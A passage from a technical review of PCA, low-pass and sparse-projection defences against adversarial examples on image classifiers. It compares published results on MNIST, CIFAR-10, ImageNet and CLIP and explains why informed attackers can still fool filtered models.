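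Carlini and Wagner measured a gain of nearly 3 times, while Bhagoji and colleagues, who proposed the filter, measured 1.4 times with the same architecture and family of attacks. Several differences could explain the gap. Carlini and Wagner kept 25 components instead of 40, used a targeted attack, and averaged the distances over all the images, whereas Bhagoji and colleagues reported the perturbation size at which 90% of attacks succeed. Neither paper contains an experiment that separates these explanations.

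Carlini and Wagner still reached a negative verdict because they also compared the best filtered network with undefended convolutional networks. The $K=25$ network was less robust than almost any of these, and an undefended convolutional network also had a higher clean accuracy of 99.5%. In the same paper, they report an average distance of 2.05 for adversarial examples against an undefended MNIST network. If that network is representative of the convolutional baseline, the average distance was below about 2 for the $K=25$ network and below about 0.7 for the $K=784$ network.

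They then tested whether the weak result came only from using a fully connected network. They put a reconstruction filter in front of a convolutional network, trained the network on the projected images, and compared it with the same network without the filter. The filtered network was no more robust. With 25 or more components, its accuracy on clean images was about 99%, and it made roughly twice as many errors as the unfiltered network.

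### Two baselines

In both papers, the informed attacker finds adversarial examples, and the filter increases the distance to them for fully connected networks but barely changes it for convolutional ones. The agreement on convolutional networks matters because the two groups built those networks and ran their attacks independently. The papers disagree about the comparison that determines whether the filter works.

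Bhagoji and colleagues compare each filtered classifier with the same kind of classifier without the filter. In that comparison, the filter makes linear SVMs and fully connected networks more robust, and they present its ability to work with different kinds of classifier as an advantage. Carlini and Wagner compare the filtered system with the best undefended model available to the defender. On MNIST, that is a convolutional network, which is more accurate than the filtered system and takes a larger perturbation to fool.

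To measure how deleting the trailing components affects a network, a researcher has to hold the architecture fixed, as Bhagoji and colleagues did and as Carlini and Wagner did in their convolutional test. Someone choosing a digit classifier to deploy should instead compare every available model, and has no reason to choose the filtered fully connected network.

Carlini and Wagner's general conclusion that limiting the attacker to the leading components is "not effective" is somewhat stronger than their data support, because the limit nearly tripled the distance for the fully connected network. Their results support the more limited claim that the filter adds nothing to a convolutional network and adds less to a fully connected one than the defender would gain by switching to convolution. Both groups also worked with a small range of data. Carlini and Wagner tested the filter only on MNIST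 and warn that defences which raise distances there usually raise them much less on CIFAR-10.

Later papers interpret the exchange in opposite ways. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) states that the PCA defence "fails to resist white-box attacks", and adds that using dimensionality reduction to make image classifiers robust is counterintuitive because it damages the information they need. Jere and colleagues cite the same two papers as evidence that PCA is an effective defence against certain attacks on smaller datasets. Steunou and colleagues repeat that the filter forces attackers to use significantly more distortion. Each interpretation fits some of the experiments. The novelty-detection paper is right about convolutional networks, and the claim by Steunou and colleagues holds best for linear SVMs on MNIST. The interpretation by Jere and colleagues is the hardest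 to defend, since Carlini and Wagner tested the filter in order to reject it.

### Is a larger distance enough?

Since Bhagoji and colleagues wanted only to move adversarial examples further away, finding some against a filtered classifier is no objection in their view.

A large enough perturbation will always succeed, so it is reasonable to judge a defence by how large the perturbation has to be. Carlini and Wagner also measure robustness this way, using the L2 distance to the nearest adversarial example.

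The goal is flawed because it sets no minimum increase in distance. Carlini and Wagner called the retraining defence of Grosse and colleagues ineffective, although it increased the average distance by 10%, which would meet a goal of "further away than before". The filter's gain is much larger than that for fully connected networks, but its marginal gain for the convolutional network would also meet the goal.

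One natural minimum is the size at which a person would notice the change, but the two groups' estimates of it differ widely. Bhagoji and colleagues say that perturbations of MNIST digits begin to be clearly visible at a length of about 1.3, while Carlini and Wagner say that a length of 3.81 "begins to allow humans to notice". Neither group supports its figure with measurements of what people noticed. Perturbations of the same length can also look quite different, and Bhagoji and colleagues argue that those needed to fool a filtered classifier are easier to see.

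By the lower threshold, the filter gives linear SVMs modest protection. At size 1.3, the attack succeeded on every digit without the filter and on about 77% with it, so about one digit in four needed a visible perturbation. For the fully connected network at $k=30$, the single-step gradient attack at size 1.44 succeeded on 91.95% of digits without the filter and 43.41% with it. More than half of the digits would therefore need a visible change, though a stronger attack would probably lower that share. By the higher threshold, the filter gives the SVM almost no protection, since the attack succeeds on 98% of digits at size 2.5 and $k=40$.

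Carlini and Wagner seem to care more about the final distance than about the factor by which it grew, judging by how they treat another defence. That defence runs the network several times with randomly chosen units switched off and rejects an input if the answers vary too much. On MNIST it raised the average distance from 2.05 to 3.68, a factor of 1.8, compared with nearly 3 for the PCA filter. Yet they called it the only one of the ten defences that was not completely broken. The network was already robust without the defence, and the final distance was close to what they regard as the limit of human perception. On CIFAR-10 the defence raised the distance about fivefold, but the adversarial images remained imperceptible.

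The argument for the filter is stronger where a defender has no better architecture to switch to. Convolutional networks outperform fully connected ones on photographs and digits because neighbouring pixels are related. A list of 561 summary measurements from motion sensors has no such layout, so the convolutional network that Carlini and Wagner prefer is not obviously an option. A defender who must use a linear classifier on this data can compare it with and without the filter, as Bhagoji and colleagues did. At size 1.0, the optimal attack succeeded on 99.56% of inputs without the filter, 91.75% with $k=70$, and 76.21% with $k=30$.

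## Why small perturbations still exist among the leading components

A classifier behind a PCA filter receives only the leading coefficients, so if it can tell a 4 from a 9, a large enough change to those coefficients must change its answer. This alone doesn't guarantee that a small change is enough. Small perturbations exist because the classifier adds up evidence from many components, so an attacker can change all of them slightly at once and the effects add up.

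### Many small shifts add up

Take a linear classifier that gives an image the score $s$ and puts weights of the same size $u$ on $n$ of the retained coefficients. If the attacker shifts each of these coefficients by $t$ in the harmful direction, the score falls by $nut$. It reaches zero when

$$t=\frac{s}{nu},\qquad \|\delta\|_2=t\sqrt n=\frac{s}{u\sqrt n}.$$

With $s=10$ and $u=1$, an attacker who can change only one coefficient has to move it by 10. If the attacker can change 100 coefficients, moving each by 0.1 is enough, and the whole perturbation has a length of 1.

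This formula describes one fixed classifier and an attacker who can reach more or fewer of its components. It doesn't compare classifiers trained on different numbers of components, because each useful component also adds to the score. A fairer comparison holds clean accuracy fixed. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and each of the $n$ coefficients has a mean of $+\mu$ in one class and $-\mu$ in the other. Within a class, the coefficients vary independently and normally with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best classifier adds up the coefficients and checks the sign. The sum has a mean of $\pm n\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt n\,\sigma$, so an accuracy of 99% requires $\sqrt n\,\mu/\sigma=2.33$. An image at its class mean reaches the boundary when every coefficient has moved by $\mu$, which makes the shift needed per component

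$$t=\mu=\frac{2.33\,\sigma}{\sqrt n}.$$

| Useful components | Shift needed in each | Length of the perturbation | Typical distance between two images of the same class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.33\,\sigma$ | $2.33\,\sigma$ | $1.4\,\sigma$ |
| 25 | $0.47\,\sigma$ | $2.33\,\sigma$ | $7.1\,\sigma$ |
| 100 | $0.23\,\sigma$ | $2.33\,\sigma$ | $14.1\,\sigma$ |

At a fixed accuracy, the perturbation an attacker needs stays the same length as the number of useful components grows, but it becomes smaller relative to natural variation. With 100 useful components, two images of the same class typically differ by six times the length of this perturbation, which changes no single coefficient by more than a quarter of its ordinary spread.

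The model also explains why the filter has only limited success. The length of the perturbation is proportional to $\sigma$, so if a filter makes the classifier rely on components whose $\sigma$ is twice as large and accuracy doesn't change, the length doubles. Carlini and Wagner measured a similarly limited gain on MNIST, where the length nearly tripled. The model can explain why the length grows but can't predict by how much, because real coefficients are neither independent nor normal and neural networks don't combine evidence optimally.

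### Leading components and low spatial frequencies

Much of the evidence about photographs comes from attacks confined to low spatial frequencies. These attacks are relevant to PCA filters because the leading components of natural images look like smooth waves.

The reason is that pixel statistics are roughly the same everywhere in a photograph. Two neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values whether they are on the left of the image or on the right. The covariance of two pixels therefore depends only on the gap between them. For a single row of pixels, this means that the entry of the covariance matrix for pixels $p$ and $q$ is some function $c(p-q)$. Now multiply this matrix by a wave of frequency $\omega$, written as $e^{i\omega q}$, a compact way of handling a cosine and a sine together:

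$$\sum_q c(p-q)\,e^{i\omega q}=e^{i\omega p}\sum_r c(r)\,e^{-i\omega r}=g(\omega)\,e^{i\omega p}.$$

Multiplying the covariance matrix by the wave gives the same wave times a number. The wave is therefore an eigenvector of the matrix, which makes it a principal component, and its eigenvalue $g(\omega)$ is the variance, or power, of the images at that frequency.

The order of the components follows from how power changes with frequency. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) measured power in 128 by 128 pixel patches and found that it falls roughly as $1/f^2$ over more than a tenfold range of frequencies, which matches measurements others had made over several decades. A wave with half the frequency of another therefore has about four times the variance, so PCA ranks it higher. *Spectral Networks and Locally Connected Networks on Graphs* (2013) concludes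 from these two facts that the components of natural images run essentially from low to high frequencies.

The match between principal components and waves is close but not exact. The calculation above is exact only if the row of pixels wraps around, but in a real image the pixels at the edge have neighbours on one side only. Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, rely on a theorem that holds as the image size goes to infinity, and they tested how well it describes all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Most Fourier coefficients had a nearly normal distribution, and the covariance matrix of 32 randomly chosen squared coefficients was close to diagonal, so waves of different frequencies vary almost independently even at 32 by 32 pixels. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) shows the principal components of 400,000 natural patches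 of 16 by 16 pixels, and cautions that it is hard to establish how good the wave approximation is for small patches.

Low-frequency attacks are a limited test of PCA filters for three reasons. First, many datasets are not uniform across positions. MNIST, which was used in most tests of PCA filters, has a blank border, so its components are not simple waves. Second, the low-frequency attacks below treat the red, green and blue channels separately, but in photographs the three mostly rise and fall together. PCA on all three therefore ranks a smooth change in brightness well above an equally smooth shift from red to green, and a filter could delete part of a low-frequency perturbation that relies on colour contrast. Third, most of the defences in these studies are not linear projections, and, unlike Bhagoji and colleagues, nobody retrained the classifiers on the filtered images.

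### Searching only the low frequencies

Guo and colleagues restricted the Carlini-Wagner attack on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, to the lowest 28 by 28 waves in each colour channel. These make up 2,352 directions, 1 in 64, yet the perturbations were only about 1.6 times as long as unrestricted ones. If the network is roughly linear near each image, the restriction lengthens perturbations by the factor $\|g\|_2/\|Pg\|_2$, where $g$ is the gradient and $P$ projects onto the allowed directions. A factor of 1.6 implies that these directions hold about 40% of the gradient's squared length. The lowest 14 by 14 waves, 0.4% of all directions, hold about 17%. The network is therefore far more sensitive to a typical low frequency than to a typical direction, which makes sense if it classifies largely by shapes and large regions of colour.

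In the same experiment, the attack failed more often when too few components were left to add up. It succeeded on nearly all images with 588 directions, but on only 56% with 147. The average perturbation was no larger with 147 directions than with 588, probably because the average leaves out the images on which the attack failed. A PCA filter on photographs could give real protection if $k$ were very small, but the classifier would then have only those $k$ directions to use.

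Guo and colleagues also added random noise of a fixed L2 length to 1,000 ImageNet images, drawing it either from all frequencies or from only the lowest. Noise from the full space changed the classifier's answer least often, and noise from the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each dimension changed it most often. Because random noise doesn't follow the gradient, this result means that harmful directions are more common among the low frequencies, not just that a good search can find them there.

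This reduces the number of queries needed by an attacker who can only submit images and see the network's outputs. Besides the nearly fourfold reduction for the boundary attack, Guo and colleagues found a smaller one for a targeted attack that estimates the gradient from the network's loss on random trials. Restricting the trials to the lower half of the frequencies in each dimension reduced the median number of queries from 22,389 to 12,444, raised the success rate from 94.7% to 98.6%, and left the average length of the perturbation almost unchanged (6.92 instead of 6.85). They also used about 1,000 queries to change the top label that Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, gave a photograph.

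Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) independently reached a similar result in *Guessing Smart*. They replaced the boundary attack's random noise with Perlin noise, a smooth pattern from computer graphics. In a targeted attack on an ImageNet network with a limit of 15,000 queries, this change alone raised the success rate from 33% to 57%. They reasoned that an attacker should do better by avoiding high-frequency noise from the start, because the best defences of the time removed it. The same reasoning applies to PCA filters.

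The low-frequency boundary attack got past JPEG compression and reduced colour depth without information about which defence was in use. An attacker may likewise not need to know a PCA filter's components or cutoff, because generic smooth noise already lies mostly in the directions the filter keeps.

### The competition defences of 2017

The smaller search space alone does not explain why low-frequency attacks work. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker compared four masks on the waves of a 299 by 299 image, which kept low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies. In each comparison, the masks kept equal numbers of waves. For example, a mask of size 128 keeps $128^2/299^2$, or 18.3%, of them. If only the size of the space mattered, the four masks would do equally well, but the low-frequency mask beat the other three in every comparison.

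Their targets were the four top-placing defences from a competition at NeurIPS 2017, a machine learning conference. Each defence changed the image before classifying it:

- a trained denoiser
- random resizing and padding
- a set of small shears, shifts, zooms and rotations
- median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood

Sharma and colleagues tested all four on the same network, which its developers had trained on both clean images and adversarial examples. Each step of the attack followed the sign of a running average of past gradients, a method that had won the competition's attack track. The attack could change each pixel by up to 16/255, or up to 32/255 when it had to produce a particular wrong label.

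They first attacked that network alone, as an attacker who knows the network but not the defence would, and then submitted the same images to the network with a defence in front. Unrestricted perturbations lost much of their effect, but low-frequency ones did far better in every setting. Against the winning denoiser, the low-frequency perturbations succeeded as often as they did with no denoiser. Here the denoiser let the attack through unchanged, as the PCA filter does with a perturbation in the retained subspace, even though a denoiser is not a projection.

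Against undefended networks, the low-frequency attack did worse than the unrestricted one and didn't transfer better between them. This agrees with the measurements by Guo and colleagues, because an undefended network is vulnerable at other frequencies too, and an attacker who ignores those needs a larger perturbation. The low-frequency attack has an advantage only when a defence already blocks the other frequencies. Sharma and colleagues suggest that training on adversarial examples left networks vulnerable at low frequencies, perhaps because that training rarely produces smooth perturbations.

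The results differ on CIFAR-10, where the target was a network trained on adversarial examples and the limit was 8/255. The unrestricted attack had a success rate of 54.6%, and the rate fell steadily as the mask shrank.

| Waves kept in each colour channel | Share of all waves | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 | 100% | 54.6% |
| 24 by 24 | 56% | 48.1% |
| 16 by 16 | 25% | 46.4% |
| 8 by 8 | 6% | 37.0% |
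| 4 by 4 | 1.6% | 26.5% |

The network got 12.9% of the clean test images wrong, and the success rates probably include those images, since even attacks that transferred from an ordinary network scored about 14%. After subtracting them, the unrestricted attack caused errors on roughly another 42% of the images, and the attack limited to the smallest mask did so on roughly another 14%. An attack using a sixty-fourth of the directions therefore caused about a third as many additional errors. Restricting the attacker helps the defender here, and a PCA filter on small images may help similarly, but the network is still quite vulnerable to perturbations made of the smoothest waves.

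### Attacks on current vision models

The networks in these experiments date from 2018 or earlier. Most were convolutional, while many current vision models are transformers, which split an image into patches and relate every patch to every other. Newer work finds that the vulnerable frequencies depend on the model.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, made adversarial images against several networks, passed them through low-pass filters of increasing width, and measured accuracy. On CIFAR-10, four standard convolutional networks reached about 40% accuracy at the best width, then fell to zero as wider filters let through more of the perturbation. These networks classified adversarial and natural images almost equally well when only the lowest frequencies were present. Three vision transformers showed an accuracy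 gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between natural and adversarial images even at low frequencies. Networks trained on adversarial examples also showed a gap at low and middle frequencies.

Chen and colleagues conclude that filtering out the middle and high frequencies can effectively reduce the vulnerability of convolutional networks. This looks optimistic, since their results peak at 40%. They attacked the unfiltered network, so this figure measures protection against an attacker who does not know about the filter, and most images still fail at the best filter width. Some of the errors come from the filter itself, which removes detail that the networks had learned to use.

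Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, studied CLIP, a model that matches images to text and is the image encoder in many vision-language systems. They found that its gradients and internal features respond strongly to middle and high frequencies. An attack confined to low frequencies needed a limit of about 16/255 per pixel to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack at 2/255.

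This factor of eight is much larger than the factor of 1.6 that Guo and colleagues measured for ResNet-50, but the two are not directly comparable. One is a per-pixel limit and the other an L2 length, the frequency bands may differ, and the models have different architectures and training. The result also seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues, because the main CLIP model in these tests is a vision transformer, but the two groups measured different things. Chen and colleagues measured how much damage an unrestricted perturbation still does after filtering, while Nie and colleagues measured how large a perturbation has to be if it contains only low frequencies. The low-frequency part of a perturbation can do some harm even if an attacker would need a much larger perturbation to use that band alone. Nie and colleagues add that the frequency bias depends on data, training method and architecture,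 though they find it consistently in large vision-language models.

Nie and colleagues included a plain low-pass filter among the defences they compared. Averaged over 16 datasets, CLIP's clean accuracy was 63.6%, and an attack limited to 1/255 brought it close to zero. With the filter, clean accuracy was 56.7% and accuracy under attack was 34.5%. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, with a limit of 4/255, accuracy fell to between 6.9% and 30.8% depending on the group of datasets. They define the attack on CLIP's own encoder, with no filter in the loss, so these figures appear to describe an attacker unaware of the filter. An attacker who knew about it could optimise the low-frequency part directly.

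Their own defence instead compares CLIP's internal features for an image before and after low-pass filtering. If the two differ too much, it adjusts the image until its features move towards those of the filtered version. This raised average accuracy at 1/255 to 58.1%. The defence assumes that the filtered image is still reliable. Nie and colleagues tested this with an attack that changes the colours of the whole image through smooth adjustment curves. Accuracy was 3.7% with the defence and 2.2% without it, because the misleading part of the change survived the low-pass filter and the defence moved the image's features towards those of a filtered image that was also misleading.

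### Errors that a person can see

A filter that makes the attacker use large, smooth changes may still make the attack easier to notice. Sharma and colleagues found that at a limit of 16/255 their unrestricted perturbations were imperceptible, but low-frequency ones with a mask of size 128 or less were visible. Nie and colleagues describe "conspicuous wavy artifacts" at the perturbation size that low-frequency attacks on CLIP require. *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) leaves low frequencies out of its attacks because changes there were too perceptible for attacks that had to go unnoticed.

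Guo and colleagues, by contrast, judged their low-frequency perturbations against ResNet-50 imperceptible even with only 588 directions. Much of the disagreement comes from the size of the perturbations. Theirs had a root mean square over all pixels of about 2 levels out of 255 with 2,352 directions and about 3 with 588. Sharma and colleagues allowed every pixel to change by up to 16 levels, and repeated sign steps tend to push many pixels close to that limit. Smooth changes are probably easier to see than fine ones of the same size, but they can still go unnoticed if they are small enough. Both groups looked at example images and did not measure what viewers detected, so their thresholds are about as uncertain as the ones for MNIST.

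Whether a filter forces an attack to be visible therefore depends on how sensitive the classifier is to the leading components. For ResNet-50, the low-frequency attack could stay small, and a filter with a similar cutoff would probably let an invisible attack through. For CLIP, the reported eightfold increase would make the attack clearly visible. However, a viewer who notices the colour attack has little reason to suspect tampering, because lighting and camera settings also change the colours of a whole photograph.

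A visible perturbation still causes an error. Sharma and colleagues note that their visible low-frequency changes hardly affect what a person recognises. In one example, the changes fool the classifier, but a viewer still sees a standing woman. Visibility protects a system only if someone looks at the image before the system acts on the classifier's answer, or if a separate check can recognise the pattern. Without either safeguard, visibility doesn't help a service that automatically labels thousands of uploaded photographs.

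Sharma and colleagues nevertheless suggest that, if the goal is only robustness to imperceptible changes, a classifier that relies on low frequencies might achieve it without the heavy computation of training on adversarial examples. This is the most favourable case for a PCA filter on photographs, but the ResNet-50 results count against it, since imperceptible perturbations within 1/64 of the directions fooled that network every time. However, nobody had trained that network to use only low frequencies, and a network trained on filtered images might have its decision boundary further away.

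## Per-image components, sparse components and added training

The low-frequency attacks stood in for principal-component attacks on photographs, partly because PCA requires so much computation for images of that size. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels contains 268,203 numbers, so the covariance matrix for a set of such photographs has about 72 billion entries. Shaham and colleagues avoided this calculation by computing new components for each image from that image alone. Other groups have restricted each component to a few pixels or changed how the network trains. An attacker who knows about such a change can try to adapt to it, but only some of these groups tested their defences against this kind of attacker.

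### Components from a single image

Shaham and colleagues treat each colour channel of an image as a table $X$ and run PCA on its rows, treating each row of pixels as a data point. The components are then patterns that many rows share. The filter rebuilds the channel from the $k$ leading patterns. In a second version, they cut the image into square patches and use the patches as data points. Neither version needs a training set.

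Leaving aside the centring step, the row version has a compact form. Any table of numbers is a sum

$$X=\sum_i \sigma_i\,w_iu_i^\top ,\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge 0,$$

in which $u_i$ is a row pattern, $w_i$ records how strongly each row uses it, and $\sigma_i$ is its overall strength. The $u_i$ are at right angles to one another, and so are the $w_i$. The filter returns the first $k$ terms of the sum.

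The patterns now depend on the image, so a perturbation alters the filter as well as its input, and the rule $F(x+\delta)=F(x)+P\delta$ fails. A leading-component attack still works. The attacker picks a $k\times k$ table of numbers $C$ and adds

$$\Delta=\sum_{i,j\le k} C_{ij}\,w_iu_j^\top .$$

This perturbation only recombines patterns that the filter keeps, and it leaves the discarded terms unchanged. The filter therefore returns its original output plus $\Delta$, as long as $\Delta$ doesn't weaken a retained pattern so much that a discarded one becomes stronger. With 36 patterns in each of three colour channels, the attacker can choose 3,888 numbers, about 1.4% of the dimensions of the image space.

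Because the projection changes with the image, an attacker can also make the filter enlarge a perturbation. Take a two-by-two image with 0.5 in the top left corner, 0.3 in the bottom right and 0 elsewhere, and let the filter keep one pattern. It keeps the 0.5 and deletes the 0.3. If the attacker raises the 0.3 to 0.55, the second pattern becomes the stronger one, and the filter keeps the 0.55 and deletes the 0.5. A perturbation of length 0.25 has changed the filter's output by 0.74. A filter with fixed components never enlarges a perturbation, because $P\delta$ is never longer than $\delta$. In a real photograph the 36th and 37th patterns are both weak, so swapping them would matter much less than in this example, but the filter could still enlarge a perturbation.

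### The test on ImageNet photographs

Shaham and colleagues tested both versions on 1,000 photographs from the NeurIPS 2017 competition, alongside JPEG compression, a low-pass filter and two methods based on wavelets (small localised waves). They tuned each defence to do best against an unaware attacker. For PCA, they kept 36 components per image in the row version and 13 components in the version that uses patches of 13 by 13 pixels. They used the public networks Inception-v3 and Inception-v4 without retraining them. The table gives clean accuracy in percent.

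| Defence | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 96.7 |
| Soft-thresholding of wavelet coefficients | 91.1 | 94.1 |
| JPEG compression | 88.3 | 91.2 |
| Low-pass filter | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| Row PCA | 79.6 | 85.3 |
| Patch PCA | 73.0 | 81.1 |

Row PCA raised Inception-v3's error rate on ordinary photographs from 4.4% to 20.4%, and patch PCA raised it to 27%, the largest increases of any defence in the comparison. On MNIST, where Bhagoji and colleagues retrained their classifiers, the filter added about one error per hundred digits. Some of the difference must arise because Inception-v3 was not retrained on filtered photographs.

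PCA gave modest protection against attackers who were unaware of the defence. When these attackers used the defender's network, JPEG did as well as or better than the other methods in most cases, and patch PCA beat it only against large fast gradient sign perturbations. When they built the perturbations on Inception-v3 and the defender used Inception-v4, neither version of PCA did well against any attack. Small perturbations hardly transferred between the two networks in that experiment, so a defence had few errors to correct.

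Shaham and colleagues tested an informed attacker with both their Filtered Gradient Attack and Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). JPEG again outperformed the other defences under both. But both attacks are weaker against PCA than they need to be. BPDA ignores the filter's derivative because it assumes that filtering hardly changes the image, and a filter that lowers the network's clean accuracy by 16 points makes that assumption doubtful. With per-image PCA, the Filtered Gradient Attack would filter the gradient using components computed from the gradient's own rows, which may not match the patterns that the filter keeps for the image.

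Both attacks also take only one sign step. An attacker could do better by differentiating through the row PCA and taking many steps. The derivative exists whenever $\sigma_k$ and $\sigma_{k+1}$ differ, although it becomes very large when they are close. Nobody ran that attack, so the accuracies Shaham and colleagues measured are probably too favourable to PCA.

### The point at which the label changes

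Jere and colleagues also run PCA on the rows of each image, but they use it to detect attacks. They join the three colour values, so a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 rows of 672 numbers and yields 224 components. Their detector follows four steps:

1. Classify the full image and note the winning class.
2. Remove the weakest remaining component, rebuild the image and classify it again.
3. Repeat until the winning class changes.
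4. Record the number of components at that point, $k$, and a probability, $p$.

Each image has a $(k,p)$ point, in which Jere and colleagues take $p$ to be the probability of the original winning class. Removing a few components should change a wrong label that depends on faint detail, while a correct label that depends on the main shapes should last longer.

They attacked three ImageNet networks with three methods: DeepFool, the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, and a saliency-map attack that changes as few pixels as possible. For each of the nine combinations, they gathered 100 adversarial images and 128 clean ones and trained 200 small decision trees to tell the two apart by their $(k,p)$ points. The detector averaged 94.81% accuracy on the combination it was trained on and 93.36% across other networks and attacks. Always guessing "clean" would have been about 56% accurate.

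The good transfer between networks is the most interesting part of the result, because it suggests that the three attacks leave a similar trace. However, all three look for perturbations that are small in some sense, and in every case the attacker targeted only the network. Jere and colleagues describe this as white-box access, which is accurate for the network, but the attacker didn't know about the detector.

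Gupte, Banburski and Poggio (2022), in *PCA as a defense against some adversaries*, repeated the experiment on 500 images and added two attacks with a fixed limit per pixel. They called the earlier results "highly optimistic" and noted that Jere and colleagues had not described their attack settings. On the ResNet-18 network, a linear detector's test accuracy was 99% against the Carlini-Wagner attack, about 84% against DeepFool, and between 58.5% and 81% against projected gradient descent and the fast gradient sign attack.

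### Restoring the right label

Gupte and colleagues then turned the detector into a defence. If it flags an image, the system removes components one at a time and returns the first new label that appears. There is no obvious reason for this label to be correct, and often it isn't. The table gives the share of adversarial images for which it was correct, including those the detector would have missed. For comparison, it also gives the result of taking the class with the second-highest score on the full image.

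| Attack on ResNet-18 | Strength setting | First new label is correct | Second-highest class is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | | 100% | 96.4% |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.01 | 55.5% | 10.2% |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.05 | 37.6% | 0.6% |
| DeepFool | 0.01 | 46.8% | 8.8% |
| DeepFool | 0.1 | 41.9% | 6.6% |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.03 | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.1 | 11.1% | 2.8% |
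| Fast gradient sign | 0.5 | 1.6% | 1.0% |

The perfect score against Carlini and Wagner's attack is weak evidence that the defence is strong. That attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, so it stops just past the decision boundary, with the true class a close second. Almost any disturbance then moves the image back across the boundary, and the second-highest class is correct 96.4% of the time without any PCA. On another network, VGG-11, the defence restored only 83.4% of the labels, and the second-highest class was correct for 71.6%.

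The fast gradient sign attack does not stop at the decision boundary, so the scores of many classes change and the true class is often no longer near the top. It was the weakest attack in the set, and the attacker did not know about the defence, yet it defeated the defence most often. The defence did better against projected gradient descent. At the smaller setting, the first new label was right more than half the time, compared with a tenth for the second-highest class, so removing the weak components recovers some information about the true label.

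These figures omit the errors that the defence introduces on clean images. The defence always returns a label different from the network's own, so whenever the detector flags a clean image that the network had classified correctly, the final label is wrong. The published detector accuracies don't separate these false alarms from missed attacks. At an overall accuracy of 64%, as for the fast gradient sign attack at 0.1, there could be many false alarms.

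Gupte and colleagues did not test an informed attacker, but they suspect that one could bypass the mechanism. With a higher $\kappa$ in the Carlini-Wagner attack, the wrong label should survive the removal of more components. An attacker could also optimise the perturbation directly so that the wrong label holds after the removal of, say, 150 of the 224 components. A perturbation made of the leading row patterns passes through every cutoff that keeps those patterns, so the attack on the filter also applies to the $(k,p)$ detector.

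### Components with few pixels

An ordinary principal component of MNIST puts some weight on nearly every pixel where the digits vary. Sparse PCA looks for directions of high variance that use only a few pixels each. Steunou and colleagues kept about 5% of the weights in each component, or roughly 39 of the 784 pixels, and compared the result with ordinary PCA. In both cases the classifier received only the coefficients.

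Sparsity should help when the attacker may change every pixel by a limited amount. Suppose a component has length 1 and equal weights on all 784 pixels. Each weight is $1/28$, so an attacker who moves every pixel by 0.1 in the right direction shifts the coefficient by 2.8. If the component has equal weights on 39 pixels instead, the same attacker can shift it by 0.62. For a linear classifier, the L-infinity distance to the boundary is the absolute value of the score divided by $\|W^\top u\|_1$, where the rows of $W$ are the components and $u$ holds the classifier's weights on their coefficients. Sparse components can lower $\|W^\top u\|_1$, which increases the distance if the score stays the same.

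Steunou and colleagues claim the same advantage for the L2 norm, where the distance is the score divided by $\|W^\top u\|_2$. They bound this norm by $\|u\|_2\|W\|$, where $\|W\|$ is the most that $W$ can lengthen any vector, and argue that sparsity lowers the bound. Under their own definitions it can't. Ordinary and sparse components both have length 1, but only the ordinary ones must be at right angles. This makes $\|W\|$ exactly 1 for ordinary components and at least 1 for sparse ones. Sparsity could still reduce $\|W^\top u\|_2$ for a particular $u$, but the theory gives no reason to expect it. Steunou and colleagues also caution that sparsity increases the certified distance only for a given score, and nothing guarantees that the score stays the same.

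Their experiments fit this reading. They trained a small fully connected network on 100 to 200 components of MNIST and of a greyscale, two-class version of CIFAR-10 (airplanes and frogs). The attacks accounted for the defence by differentiating through the projection. They could change each pixel by up to 0.2, and the strongest took 20 or 40 steps.

With a limit of 0.1 per pixel on MNIST, the fast gradient sign attack brought the PCA classifier below 80% accuracy but left the sparse one above 95%. At 0.2 the sparse classifier still had about 70%, and the gap was wider under attacks with many steps. The pattern was similar on airplanes and frogs, though accuracies were lower. The sparse classifier had only a slight advantage against a black-box attack that changes random squares of the image, using 5,000 queries.

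Under the L2 norm, the two classifiers performed about equally on MNIST for small perturbations and differed only for larger ones. Steunou and colleagues tested sizes only up to 0.2, which is small if these are plain L2 lengths. Bhagoji and colleagues had needed a length of 1.5 to fool an undefended fully connected network on 90% of the digits. The L2 test therefore covers a range in which even an undefended network does fairly well.

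Sparse PCA beats ordinary PCA by a large margin against an attacker who knows the defense and can change each pixel only by a limited amount. The comparison doesn't include a network without projection, or a convolutional network, the baseline that mattered most to Carlini and Wagner. An attacker can still confine the perturbation to the directions that the sparse components span.

### Projecting only the training images

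The low-frequency experiments did not include a network trained on filtered photographs. In 2020, Li, Cheng and colleagues trained one in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds*. They projected the training images onto the leading components but ran the trained network on unfiltered images. Because the deployed system has no filter, the standard white-box attack on the network is already that of an informed attacker.

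Their starting point is a measurement. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at an image, and let

$$\alpha_d=\frac{\sum_{i\le d}(v_i^\top g)^2}{\|g\|_2^2}$$

be the share of its squared length in the first $d$ principal components. On CIFAR-10 the first 300 components hold 96.85% of the variance of the images. For a normally trained DenseNet, a convolutional network, they held 4% of the gradient. A gradient spread evenly over all 3,072 directions would have had 9.8% there. The smallest perturbations that Li and colleagues could find had almost the same distribution over the components as the gradient.

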